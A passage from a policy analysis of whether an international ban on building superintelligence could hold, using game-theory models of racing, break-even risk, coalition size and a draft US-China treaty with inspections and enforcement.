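*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post of August 2026, derives the same break-even. If losing control is 99 times as bad as winning is good, stopping is the better choice at any risk above 1 per cent. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who wrote that deterrence could not work unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%". That threshold is right only if winning is at least as good as doom is bad.

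Some people might value winning that highly. One reader of the post noted that for an individual leader, superintelligence could mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. If V equals L, the break-even rises to 50 per cent.

Three other considerations affect the break-even risk. One is who bears the loss. If a superintelligence killed everyone, the defector would die too, but it might ignore everyone else's deaths, and lesser disasters could fall mainly on other countries. If the defector bore only 10 of the 90, its break-even would be 50 per cent. If instead the defector lost 90, the whole world lost 9,000, and only the defector gained from success, the world's break-even would be about 0.1 per cent. At any risk between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the gamble would then be good for the defector and bad for the world.

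Another is whether the defector expects someone else to build AGI anyway. Let b be the probability that someone else will do so if it stops, and M the expected cost to it if they do. Stopping is then worth −bM instead of 0, and defecting pays when

r < (V + bM)/(V + L).

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds a superintelligence. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers as bad as losing control. Building is therefore less likely to end in disaster than stopping, so America builds even if it sees no other benefit in success. If it also values success at 10 and either disaster at −90, it will accept any risk of losing control below 28 per cent.

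This example assumes that building first prevents the rival from building, which a small defector could seldom count on. A country might also be able to reduce the loss M. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* that the United States develop ways to counter AI-enabled military threats instead of relying on winning the race. A country that could survive a rival's lead would have less reason to gamble on building AGI.

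Sanctions, by contrast, make defecting less attractive. If a defector expects to lose S on average from sanctions, defecting is worthwhile only when r < (V − S)/(V + L). Without sanctions, the party that puts the risk at 2 per cent expects to gain 8 by defecting, so S must be more than 8 to deter it.

| Case, with V = 10 and L = 90 unless stated | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| No other considerations | 10% |
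| Winning is worth as much as losing control costs (V = 90) | 50% |
| Only 10 of the 90 falls on the defector | 50% |
| 20% chance that a rival builds anyway, at a cost of 90 | 28% |
| Expected sanctions of 5 | 5% |

Stopping a project before it succeeds is a more efficient deterrent than punishing it afterwards. Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, assumes that an audit of a defector would detect it 80 per cent of the time. If inspectors detected and halted projects at that rate, the party's expected gain would fall from 8 to 1.6, and a penalty of just over 2 for those caught would be enough to deter it. Sanctions imposed after a project succeeds may not deter at all, because nobody may be able to punish a country that controls a superintelligence.

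### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

People who think a ban is impossible often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by building, whatever the other does, while people who think a ban is possible often describe it as an assurance game, in which each party prefers to stop if it is confident the other will too. The table gives one party's payoffs in each game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use the prisoner's dilemma payoffs to illustrate a view they oppose, and Katzke and Futerman use the assurance game payoffs to illustrate their own view. Only the order of the numbers within each column matters.

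| What the two parties do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3 | 10 |
| This party builds, the other stops | 4 | 2 |
| Both build | 2 | 1 |
| This party stops, the other builds | 0 | 0 |

In both the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game, a party that expects the other to build AGI should build it too. If it expects the other to stop, it gains by cheating in the prisoner's dilemma (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), so a treaty needs penalties strong enough to change the payoffs. In the assurance game it loses by cheating (2 instead of 10), so a treaty mainly needs to convince each party that the other is complying.

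If both parties think the risk is below the break-even point, V/(V + L), they are in a prisoner's dilemma or something even less favourable to a ban. If both think it is above, they are in an assurance game. The formula applies to a party that knows the other has stopped, so fear of the other side's victory doesn't affect the result. That fear matters when a party isn't sure the other has stopped.

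Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who wants to race has already accepted premises that make racing irrational. If superintelligence could overwhelm a superpower's armies, a state that lost control of it would be in mortal danger. A jump in capability sudden enough to give a state a decisive advantage would also leave very little time to work out how to control the superintelligence. Even success could destroy the winner's political system, since the few people in charge of the superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens.

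In the formula, a more powerful AI increases both V and L. If both double, the break-even stays at 10 per cent. If faster development also makes the AI harder to control, r rises and the case for defecting gets weaker.

This is a good reply to someone who assumes that power only makes the prize bigger, but it doesn't prove that the race is an assurance game. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They say that a "non-negligible" probability of disaster is enough to make both sides prefer not to build, but it isn't always enough. With V = 10 and L = 90, a party that believed building carried a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone would still build, even though that chance is far from negligible.

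An assurance game can also end badly. Suppose the two parties are equally likely to win a race, and each loses as much from the other's success as it would gain from its own. These are the assumptions in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. A party should then stop only if its confidence that the other will stop is greater than

(1 − r)V/(rL).

With V = 10 and L = 90, a party that puts the risk at 12 per cent needs to be 81 per cent confident that the others will comply. The required confidence falls to 44 per cent at a risk of 20 per cent, and to 11 per cent at a risk of 50 per cent. So a state that is very worried about AGI can accept fairly weak inspections, but a state just above the break-even risk needs excellent ones.

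Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, analyse a more detailed version in which racing carries a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe and one side may be ahead. Suppose the sides are equal, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure superintelligence is possible. Their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable if losing control is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If losing control is 8.9 times as bad, each side would pause even if the other raced.

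The weaker side is harder to persuade to pause. If it has a 10 per cent chance of winning when both sides pause, racing alone raises its chance to 33 per cent. It will hold back only if losing control is at least 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, while the leader prefers to pause in any case, as long as the weaker side does too. A laggard has more to gain when a strong rival pauses than the rival has when the laggard pauses, which makes an agreement that depends on small countries' restraint harder to sustain.

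These thresholds are for a pause, after which someone may still build superintelligence safely. A permanent ban rules that out for everyone. If stopping is worth nothing to a party, a 15 per cent risk of losing control deters it only when losing control is at least 5.7 times as bad as winning is good, compared with 1.6 times for a pause between equals. The prohibition in the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which could end once there was scientific consensus on safety and public support, might therefore be easier for a self-interested government to accept than a permanent ban.

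Abraham and colleagues use a different model, in which one of two countries is certain to build AGI and each chooses between careful and accelerated development. It is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from getting ahead is greater than the shared harm from the added danger. In a version where the countries choose again every round until AGI arrives, cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and careful development brings large benefits in the meantime. A treaty that kept today's AI products on the market would therefore make cooperation easier, because complying would be profitable. As AGI got closer, though, a threat to retaliate next year would deter less.

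### What leaders seem to believe

The greatest threat to a ban is the belief that superintelligence would be enormously powerful and fairly easy to control. Leaders who think it is science fiction have little reason to sign a ban but also little reason to race, while those who think it would be powerful and hard to control have a strong reason to want everyone to stop.

Roussel and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 per cent of more than 2,700 surveyed researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. That risk is close to the break-even in the example, where V = 10 and L = 90, so about half of the researchers would build AGI if they knew that everyone else had stopped.

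Some heads of AI companies put the risk above that line. Amodei and Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, have given probabilities of 10 per cent or more for catastrophe. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that the probability is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is "probably non-negligible". All four still run companies that are building advanced AI. Believing in a 10 per cent risk hasn't been enough to make Amodei or Musk stop alone. They may still be sincere, since each expects the other companies to continue if he stops.

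The evidence about heads of state is thinner. President Donald Trump wrote in 2026 that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he thinks the prize is huge, but we can infer little from it about how he rates the danger. Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, and Rendall and colleagues judge that China doesn't yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Neither has publicly given even a rough value for r.

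Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried. They point to the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and to the AI safety institutes that several governments have since set up. But the latest government action they give a date for is from May 2024, and setting up an institute to study a risk is weak evidence that a government would give up what it could gain from AGI.

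It may also be hard to convince leaders that AGI is dangerous without convincing them that they could gain a lot by building it first. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also realise that falling months behind might mean falling behind permanently. If he is right, warnings will raise V, M and r together. Whether the warnings make a ban more likely then depends on whether they raise r past the break-even, and whether each government believes that the others have changed their minds too.

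### When several teams race

If a ban failed and several defectors raced one another, each would probably take more risks than it would alone. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model of why. Each of n teams has an ability to build AI, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest ability minus safety builds the first AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

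A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. The number e measures enmity: at e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team picks its level of safety so that it could not do better by changing it alone. If nobody knows anyone's ability, including their own, the probability of disaster is

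1 − μ/(en),

or zero when μ is at least en. More teams mean more danger because precautions cost a team speed whether or not it wins, but they protect it from causing a disaster only if it does win. With more teams each is less likely to win, so it has less reason to be careful.

The table applies the model's formulas to teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, meaning ability can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution.

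| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with 2 teams | With 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge is dangerous here because teams can use it to judge when cutting corners will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that sees a rival close behind drops precautions to stay in front. Reducing enmity to e = 0.5 lowers the 60 per cent in the table to 20 per cent. Extra teams generally increase the danger, but they can reduce it when ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

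The model has serious limits as a guide to a ban. The teams choose only once, and none can choose not to build. In the model, a disaster is also never worse for a team than a hated rival's success, but someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone might much prefer the rival's success. When Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be the worse outcome, a stable pause becomes possible even between bitter enemies.

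The finding about knowledge raises a problem for inspections. In an assurance game, parties need to know that the others have stopped, so inspections make a ban more stable. But if some parties are still building, they could learn from the same inspections how close their rivals are, which could encourage them to cut corners. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust one another enough to reach an agreement.

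## How does the chance of failure change with the number of parties?

Adding a party makes a ban more likely to fail if that party could build AGI by itself and decides independently of the rest. A party that can't build AGI, or that reliably follows a larger neighbour, adds almost nothing to the risk. The number of governments a worldwide ban would cover, about 190, is therefore a poor guide to how likely it would be to fail.

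### Sums, best shots and weakest links

A public good is something that benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways in which individual efforts combine to produce a public good. The amount produced depends on the total effort under a summation rule, on the largest single effort under a best-shot rule, and on the smallest under a weakest-link rule.

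Scott Barrett, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), applied a similar division to countries. If an asteroid were heading for Earth, one country with a good enough missile system could save all the others. Polio is the opposite, because the world can't eradicate it until every country does. With carbon emissions, the result depends on the sum of all countries' cuts. Jonathan Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, points out that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter, so the rest of the world can slow climate change without them.

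Among the actors able to build AGI, a ban is a weakest-link good, because everyone's safety depends on whichever of them holds back least. Among suppliers, it is closer to a best-shot good, where one party's effort can be enough. A supplier with no competitors, such as ASML, can block a newcomer by refusing to sell. Where several companies make the same part, as with high-bandwidth memory, all of them have to refuse. A country with no AI chips and no way of getting any can't build AGI, so its participation doesn't change the chance of failure.

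Even for builders, the weakest-link description is slightly too pessimistic. Each developer that stops leaves the others with less research to copy, which delays AGI even if someone else carries on. Economists call this a "weaker-link" good, meaning that the smallest effort counts most but larger efforts still help. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that self-enforcing arrangements for such goods can leave everyone better off.

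Pacing is even further from a weakest-link good, because every developer that slows down removes some of the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that all keep working and add to a shared risk of catastrophe. Each company gets the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger this creates. With more companies, that part shrinks, so each one speeds up. If every extra company brings its own danger, companies may slow down a little as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

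In Gan's main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. If a rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance would fall to about 4 per cent. If only one company adopted that pace, its rivals would slow down only partly and the risk would fall much less. The 75 per cent is an assumption, so the contrast between the cases is more informative than the exact numbers.

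### What 99 per cent reliability adds up to

Suppose that each of n parties complies with probability p, and that their decisions are independent. Any one of them can then expect all the others to comply with probability

p^(n − 1).

If each party independently complies with probability p = 0.99, the chance that all the others comply, from one party's point of view, is 98 per cent with 3 parties, 91 per cent with 10 and 15 per cent with 190. For one of 190 parties to be 90 per cent sure of all the others, each would have to comply with probability 0.9994, failing about once in 1,800 times.

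A ban with no end date also has to hold every year, so in the table's last two columns 0.99 is the chance that a party complies in any one year. The last column also assumes that the other parties find four out of five violations and stop them before they succeed.

| Parties able to build AGI | All the others comply | Nobody defects for 30 years | No defector succeeds for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
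| 3 | 98% | 40% | 84% |
| 10 | 91% | 5% | 55% |
| 190 | 15% | about 0% | about 0% |

Even if ten parties each look very reliable, at least one would almost certainly defect within a generation. Good enforcement raises the ban's chance of lasting that long from 5 to 55 per cent, a bigger improvement than cutting the number of parties from ten to three. With 190 potential builders, the ban would be very unlikely to last even with good enforcement.

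In the earlier example with V = 10 and L = 90, a party that put the risk at 12 per cent needed to be 81 per cent confident that nobody else would build. If each of the others complies with probability 0.99, that party can accept an agreement with up to 20 others. The limit rises to 80 others for a party that puts the risk at 20 per cent, and to 218, more than the number of countries in the world, for one that puts it at 50 per cent. These figures are rough because they apply a two-party rule to many parties, but they show that a large agreement needs members who are very worried.

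An agreement among parties with different levels of worry could also unravel. The least worried party leaves when its confidence in the agreement drops too low. Its departure makes the others less confident, so the next least worried may leave too. Roussel and colleagues model only two states, but they expect that more players would leave less room for a moratorium.

A country outside the treaty still adds to the chance of failure. Scher and colleagues count both holdouts and state-backed cheaters as threats to their proposed agreement. A country's signature helps only if signing makes the country more likely to comply or easier to inspect.

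### Which parties count

The simple formula treats Tuvalu and the United States alike. A better one gives each party i a probability qᵢ of trying to build AGI despite the ban, and a probability sᵢ of succeeding before anyone stops it. The ban then holds with probability

(1 − q₁s₁)(1 − q₂s₂)…(1 − qₙsₙ).

Suppose that each of 190 governments has a 5 per cent chance of trying to build AGI despite a ban. Each of the two strongest would succeed in half of its attempts, and each of the other 188 would succeed in one of 10,000. The ban would then hold with probability 95 per cent, and almost all the risk would come from the two strongest states. If chips and algorithms spread until the other 188 could each succeed in one of 100 attempts, the probability would fall to 87 per cent. If they could succeed in one of ten, it would fall to 37 per cent. The risk to a ban can therefore spread from two states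 to all 190 even if no government becomes more likely to try.

Assuming independence is also unrealistic, because governments watch one another, buy from the same suppliers and give in to the same pressure. If the 190 formed five blocs, the members of each bloc either all complied or all defected, and each bloc complied with probability 0.99, the chance that everyone complied would be 95 per cent instead of 15 per cent. The chance of failure therefore depends on roughly how many essential parties act independently, rather than on the total number of parties.

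When links between parties lead them to act alike, a ban is less likely to fail but may fail everywhere at once. For instance, a discovery that seemed to make superintelligence easy to control could tempt every bloc to break the ban in the same month. Links can also make failure more likely, since one party's restraint increases what others could gain by breaking the ban.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows how two rivals can hold each other back by watching each other. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at a steady rate. When AI's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms can't keep holding back. If it is high, holding back is stable and racing at full speed isn't. In between, either can be stable, and the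 firms keep holding back because each expects that if it cheats, the other will start racing.

That threat makes the firms more reliable only if each can quickly see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide a new model for a fixed time before releasing it. In the middle range of risk, pacing survives only if this delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a cheater can build a lead that its rival can't undo by racing later.

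### The unilateralist's curse

Even if nobody were selfish, a large number of potential builders would be dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can take some step alone that affects everyone. All of them want what is best for everyone, but each has to estimate whether the step would do good or harm. If the step is harmful and each of n actors wrongly judges it beneficial with probability p, the probability that someone takes it is

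1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each actor independently has a 5 per cent chance of going ahead with AGI, the chance that at least one does is 23 per cent for 5 actors, 40 per cent for 10 and 99 per cent for 100. Because one actor is enough, the outcome depends on whoever is most optimistic about AGI, and the larger the group, the more mistaken its most optimistic member is likely to be.

Let V = 10 and L = 90 now stand for the gains and losses to the whole world. If the true risk of losing control is 20 per cent, building AGI is a mistake, because the break-even risk is 10 per cent. Suppose governments estimate the risk independently, and their estimates vary around 20 per cent with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. About 16 per cent of the estimates will fall below the break-even. With four governments, the chance that at least one builds is about 50 per cent. With twelve it is 87 per cent.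 In practice governments read much of the same research, so their errors overlap and the chances are lower than these figures.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. At first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak, but the case shows how one well-meaning person's estimate of a rival can start a programme that others would have preferred not to pursue.

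The same formula applies when any one member can block a good step. If a ban took effect only once all 190 governments had ratified it, and each had a 1 per cent chance of refusing, it would have an 85 per cent chance of failing. This is a strong reason for a treaty to come into force as soon as the essential parties have ratified it.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three kinds of remedy for the unilateralist's curse, including sharing evidence and reasoning, which may settle the disagreement. Each actor can also correct for the curse on its own by asking what it would believe if it turned out to be the most optimistic of all, much as a sensible bidder at an auction bids less than the object seems to be worth. In one of the paper's examples, where estimates typically err by 1, each of two actors should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54. With four actors, the threshold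 rises to 1.

The third remedy is to defer to the group, for instance by following an existing law or a majority vote, even when one disagrees. National laws are not enough when the effects cross borders, because the most optimistic nation will permit what the others forbid. Bostrom and colleagues warn that a vote among those able to act may leave out people who can no longer act because they judged the step harmful and stopped working towards it. A vote among today's AI companies would have this flaw. Bostrom and colleagues also ask whether a nation that intends to go ahead whatever the result should have a vote.

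The main objection is that lone dissenters have often done a lot of good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, lists Ignaz Semmelweis, Harriet Tubman and others, and argues that societies already punish nonconformity too much. Bostrom and colleagues accept that a rule of deference might have stopped Daniel Ellsberg from leaking the Pentagon Papers. In an earlier version of their paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas admit that it might also have silenced Galileo. They add that deference can strengthen groups that are already powerful, as when the bosses of a criminal cartel learn to stick together.

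These objections are strong against a general rule of deference but much weaker against a ban on AGI. Galileo's critics could keep arguing with him after he published, whereas nobody could correct a superintelligence that had escaped control. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He argues that institutions usually limit the curse, since drug regulators will catch a chemist's overoptimism and long negotiations will restrain most countries. He names rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies as exceptions, and says that future AI belongs to all three.

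### How large a coalition can hold together

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue interests that all their members share. In a large group, each member gets only a tiny part of the benefit of its own effort, and nobody notices if it does nothing. In a small group, one member may gain enough to act alone, and the others soon see who is shirking. If every government had to monitor every other, two governments would have one relationship to monitor, ten would have 45, and 190 would have 17,955.

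Thomas Schelling, in *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), asked how many members a coalition needs before they gain from restraint even though everyone else stays out. Suppose each country that holds back loses c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit b. If b is less than c, no country gains by holding back alone. Each member of a coalition of k countries gets kb − c, so Schelling's number is the smallest k for which kb is at least c.

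Refraining from building AGI is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Barrett (1999) points out that when such a game is played only once, countries fail to secure the common good because no central authority can make them cooperate. In his theory of self-enforcing treaties, which any country may leave, the largest coalition that lasts is also Schelling's smallest worthwhile coalition, the smallest group whose members gain by cooperating even if no one else does.

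Suppose there are 190 countries. Each one that stops developing AGI loses c = 10, but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of b = 4. Three countries can form a coalition, and each gets 3 × 4 − 10 = 2. If one left, the other two would get −2 each and give up, so the country that left would lose its gain of 2. A fourth country has no reason to join, because it would get 6 as a member and gets 12 by staying out. The treaty therefore stops at three members, although each country would gain 750 if all 190 took part.

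Large coalitions form in this model only when there is little to gain. With b = 0.1, the treaty attracts 100 members, but they only break even. For another version of the model, *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) cites a result by Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis that, under a common assumption about costs and benefits, at most four countries will join, however many there are. Treaties can do better by changing the payoffs, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer did with trade sanctions against outsiders.

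### Why a ban on AGI is different

The free-rider result depends on a party still benefiting from everyone else's restraint after it leaves. A country that stops cutting its emissions, for example, still benefits from the cuts that others make. But if an essential party leaves a ban on AGI, its own project destroys the protection it got from the ban.

Let B be the harm that a party expects to avoid if the ban holds, and let c be what it gives up by not building. If all the others comply, complying is worth B − c and defecting is worth 0. So long as B is greater than c, nobody gains by leaving, and a ban among 190 parties can be as stable as one among three. Universal defection is stable too, because complying while somebody else builds costs c and protects nobody. If q is the probability that all the others comply, a party should comply when

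q > c/B.

This is the assurance game again, with c = (1 − r)V and B = rL. Adding parties matters only because it lowers q.

The result doesn't help with a party that thinks AGI is fairly safe, because B is then less than c and only enforcement would restrain it. Safer AI could reduce r and put more parties in this position. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) similarly argues that safety research can reduce the harm from a race, but that safe AI would still give an advantage to whoever built it first.

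Doubt about the others can also stop the fear of disaster from deterring a party. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models racers who would all suffer the same ruin whoever caused it. Since each racer would suffer as much if it won the race as if it lost, the ruin doesn't affect their decisions, however terrible it is and however many racers there are. A party that expects somebody to build anyway gains nothing by holding back. In an agreement among 190 independent parties that are each 99 per cent reliable, a party's own restraint would prevent disaster only 15 per cent of the time, so the party should count only 15 per cent of B.

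Experiments support the distinction between weakest-link and best-shot goods. Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* found that people free-rode least often under a weakest-link rule and most often under a best-shot rule. But Carlsson, Ek and Lange's *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* (2024) found that weakest-link groups did especially badly when they didn't know how much effort was enough, because the other members couldn't make up for one low contribution. A ban on AGI would have this problem, since nobody knows how much computing power or research is too much. Parties would find it easier to trust one another if the treaty set a clear limit, even a somewhat arbitrary one.

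Schelling's number is therefore different for a ban on AGI. A coalition against emissions can benefit its members even if a large country stays out, but a coalition against AGI does little more than buy time unless it includes every essential party. The United States and China would be enough on their own only if they could keep every other country from building AGI.

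## Could a few powerful states bind the rest?

The United States and China could probably hold most other countries to a ban, because almost everyone else who might build AGI depends on chips that those two and a few trading partners control. Neither could force the other to comply, so a ban would work only if both governments wanted one. Enforcing it would also get harder as chips spread.

Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow these two, and think the resulting coalition could suppress any development that remained outside it. But they assume the coalition's members are already very worried about superintelligence.

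### How the MIRI draft treaty would work

A draft treaty from November 2025 sets out, article by article, how a coalition of a few powerful states could bind the rest. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

The United States and China would be the founding members of an Executive Council, which would set policy. A technical body under the Council would track chips, coordinate inspections and update the definitions. The Council could act only unanimously, and any member could veto the technical body's decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change a limit alone, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

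The rules on training depend on the size of the run.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or other chips of the same total speed, would have to keep them at a site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. The owners would keep their chips and could still run existing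 models.

Members would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on faster AI chips and on training spread across many sites. Research for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis could continue.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while outsiders would normally get none. Members would need the Council's consent to sell chipmaking machines, even to each other, because a country might join, build a chip industry and then leave.

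If a country kept working towards superintelligence, members would start with diplomacy, trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and end the attack once the project had stopped. In return, all members would promise in advance not to retaliate against a necessary and proportionate attack.

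A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it could still face attack after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept developing nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards that governments could add, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's chips.

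Taiwan is a difficult case because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be very unlikely to accept it as a signatory. The draft copies an existing arrangement for nuclear technology. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits nuclear inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

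### What the treaty would cost and where it is weak

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under the treaty, the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They say the treaty would also create some openings for authoritarian rule, but think racing to superintelligence would create more.

They also admit that in mid-2025 neither government was worried enough to sign the treaty. They imagine the two working up to it in steps, starting with a joint promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids or hospitals. Hotlines and advance notice of large training runs would follow, then joint tests of inspection methods.

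Leaving today's chips in place makes the plan easier to accept but shortens the breakout time, the time a defector would need to reach the forbidden capability. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them.

A less obvious weakness is that the founders' vetoes protect them from the treaty's own procedures. A challenge inspection, a short-notice search of a suspected site, needs the agreement of the whole Council, so China and the United States could each block a search on their own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the rules.

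The founders would have to rely on their own spies and satellites, and on the threat to start building again if the other cheated. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that such a threat can keep two rivals from cheating, provided each can quickly see what the other is doing. But the treaty's formal mechanisms would bind Brazil much more tightly than either founder.

### Getting China to agree

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to throttle China's AI development unless China agrees to a deal that slows both countries. Their earlier proposal, in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), was less coercive. They wanted the two governments to back a single leading laboratory together, which would have reduced the rivalry without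 stopping AI development.

Restricting chips is the obvious way to slow AGI development. China is short of chips and might fall further behind every year if the race went on, so it would have a reason to prefer a mutual stop.

But China is already preparing to do without American chips. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), its plan for a domestic supply chain long predates the American restrictions, and the government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) describes a paradox in which export controls often make China more self-reliant. The threat to withhold chips may therefore be more effective now than in five years.

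Washington may also have used up part of its threat to withhold chips. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reported that American chips licensed for sale to China still weren't arriving in September 2026. Beijing therefore has little to lose if Washington threatens to withhold them. The United States can still restrict the remaining routes, such as smuggling and rented data centres abroad, or offer to relax its export controls.

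The United States would have to make its offer to China sincerely. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes a conflict in American policy between making deals with China over technology and strictly enforcing the controls. A ban could ease this conflict because China could use new chips only at monitored sites and only for permitted work. Under pacing, every chip sold to China might help it overtake the United States.

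Many in China would still suspect a trick. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* reports that an American who cited nuclear coordination with Moscow as a precedent at a meeting in Beijing was told that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". In the state-owned *Global Times*, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) quotes Chinese experts who think that Americans on both sides of the debate about slowing down AI want to contain China.

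A ban addresses this objection better than pacing does. Pacing may preserve the leader's advantage, but a ban with equal vetoes would stop America from extending it. China would still start with weaker models and fewer chips, so if the treaty collapsed, the United States would resume the race ahead. China might therefore ask for a limit on how many chips each side may own. The draft lets the Council cap yearly production but does not even out existing stocks.

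### Starting without the leaders

China has no threat as strong as America's threat to cut off chips. The countries best placed to pressure Washington are its own suppliers. If the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan stopped selling lithography machines, memory and finished chips, the stock of the best AI chips would almost stop growing everywhere, including in America. They could offer to resume sales once both the United States and China signed a ban.

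Most published proposals for middle powers, meaning states with some influence but no frontier AI of their own, are much milder. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to promote cooperation among them. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI by itself, but that together they can keep some freedom to choose their technology. Neither aim requires the leading AI states to stop developing AGI.

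An embargo would be risky for the suppliers. South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence, and their chip companies would lose an enormous amount of business. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman describes smaller nations as already dangerously dependent, and expects American and Chinese dominance of AI to make this worse. The leaders would also keep the tens of millions of H100-equivalents they already own. Middle powers could make a ban easier to reach by offering to join early or threatening to withhold supplies, but they probably couldn't impose one.

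### Sabotage instead of a treaty

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on threats instead of a ban. It argues that if one great power seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would fear for their survival and sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and end with strikes on its data centres. Since every power would expect this, none would try to dominate the others. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

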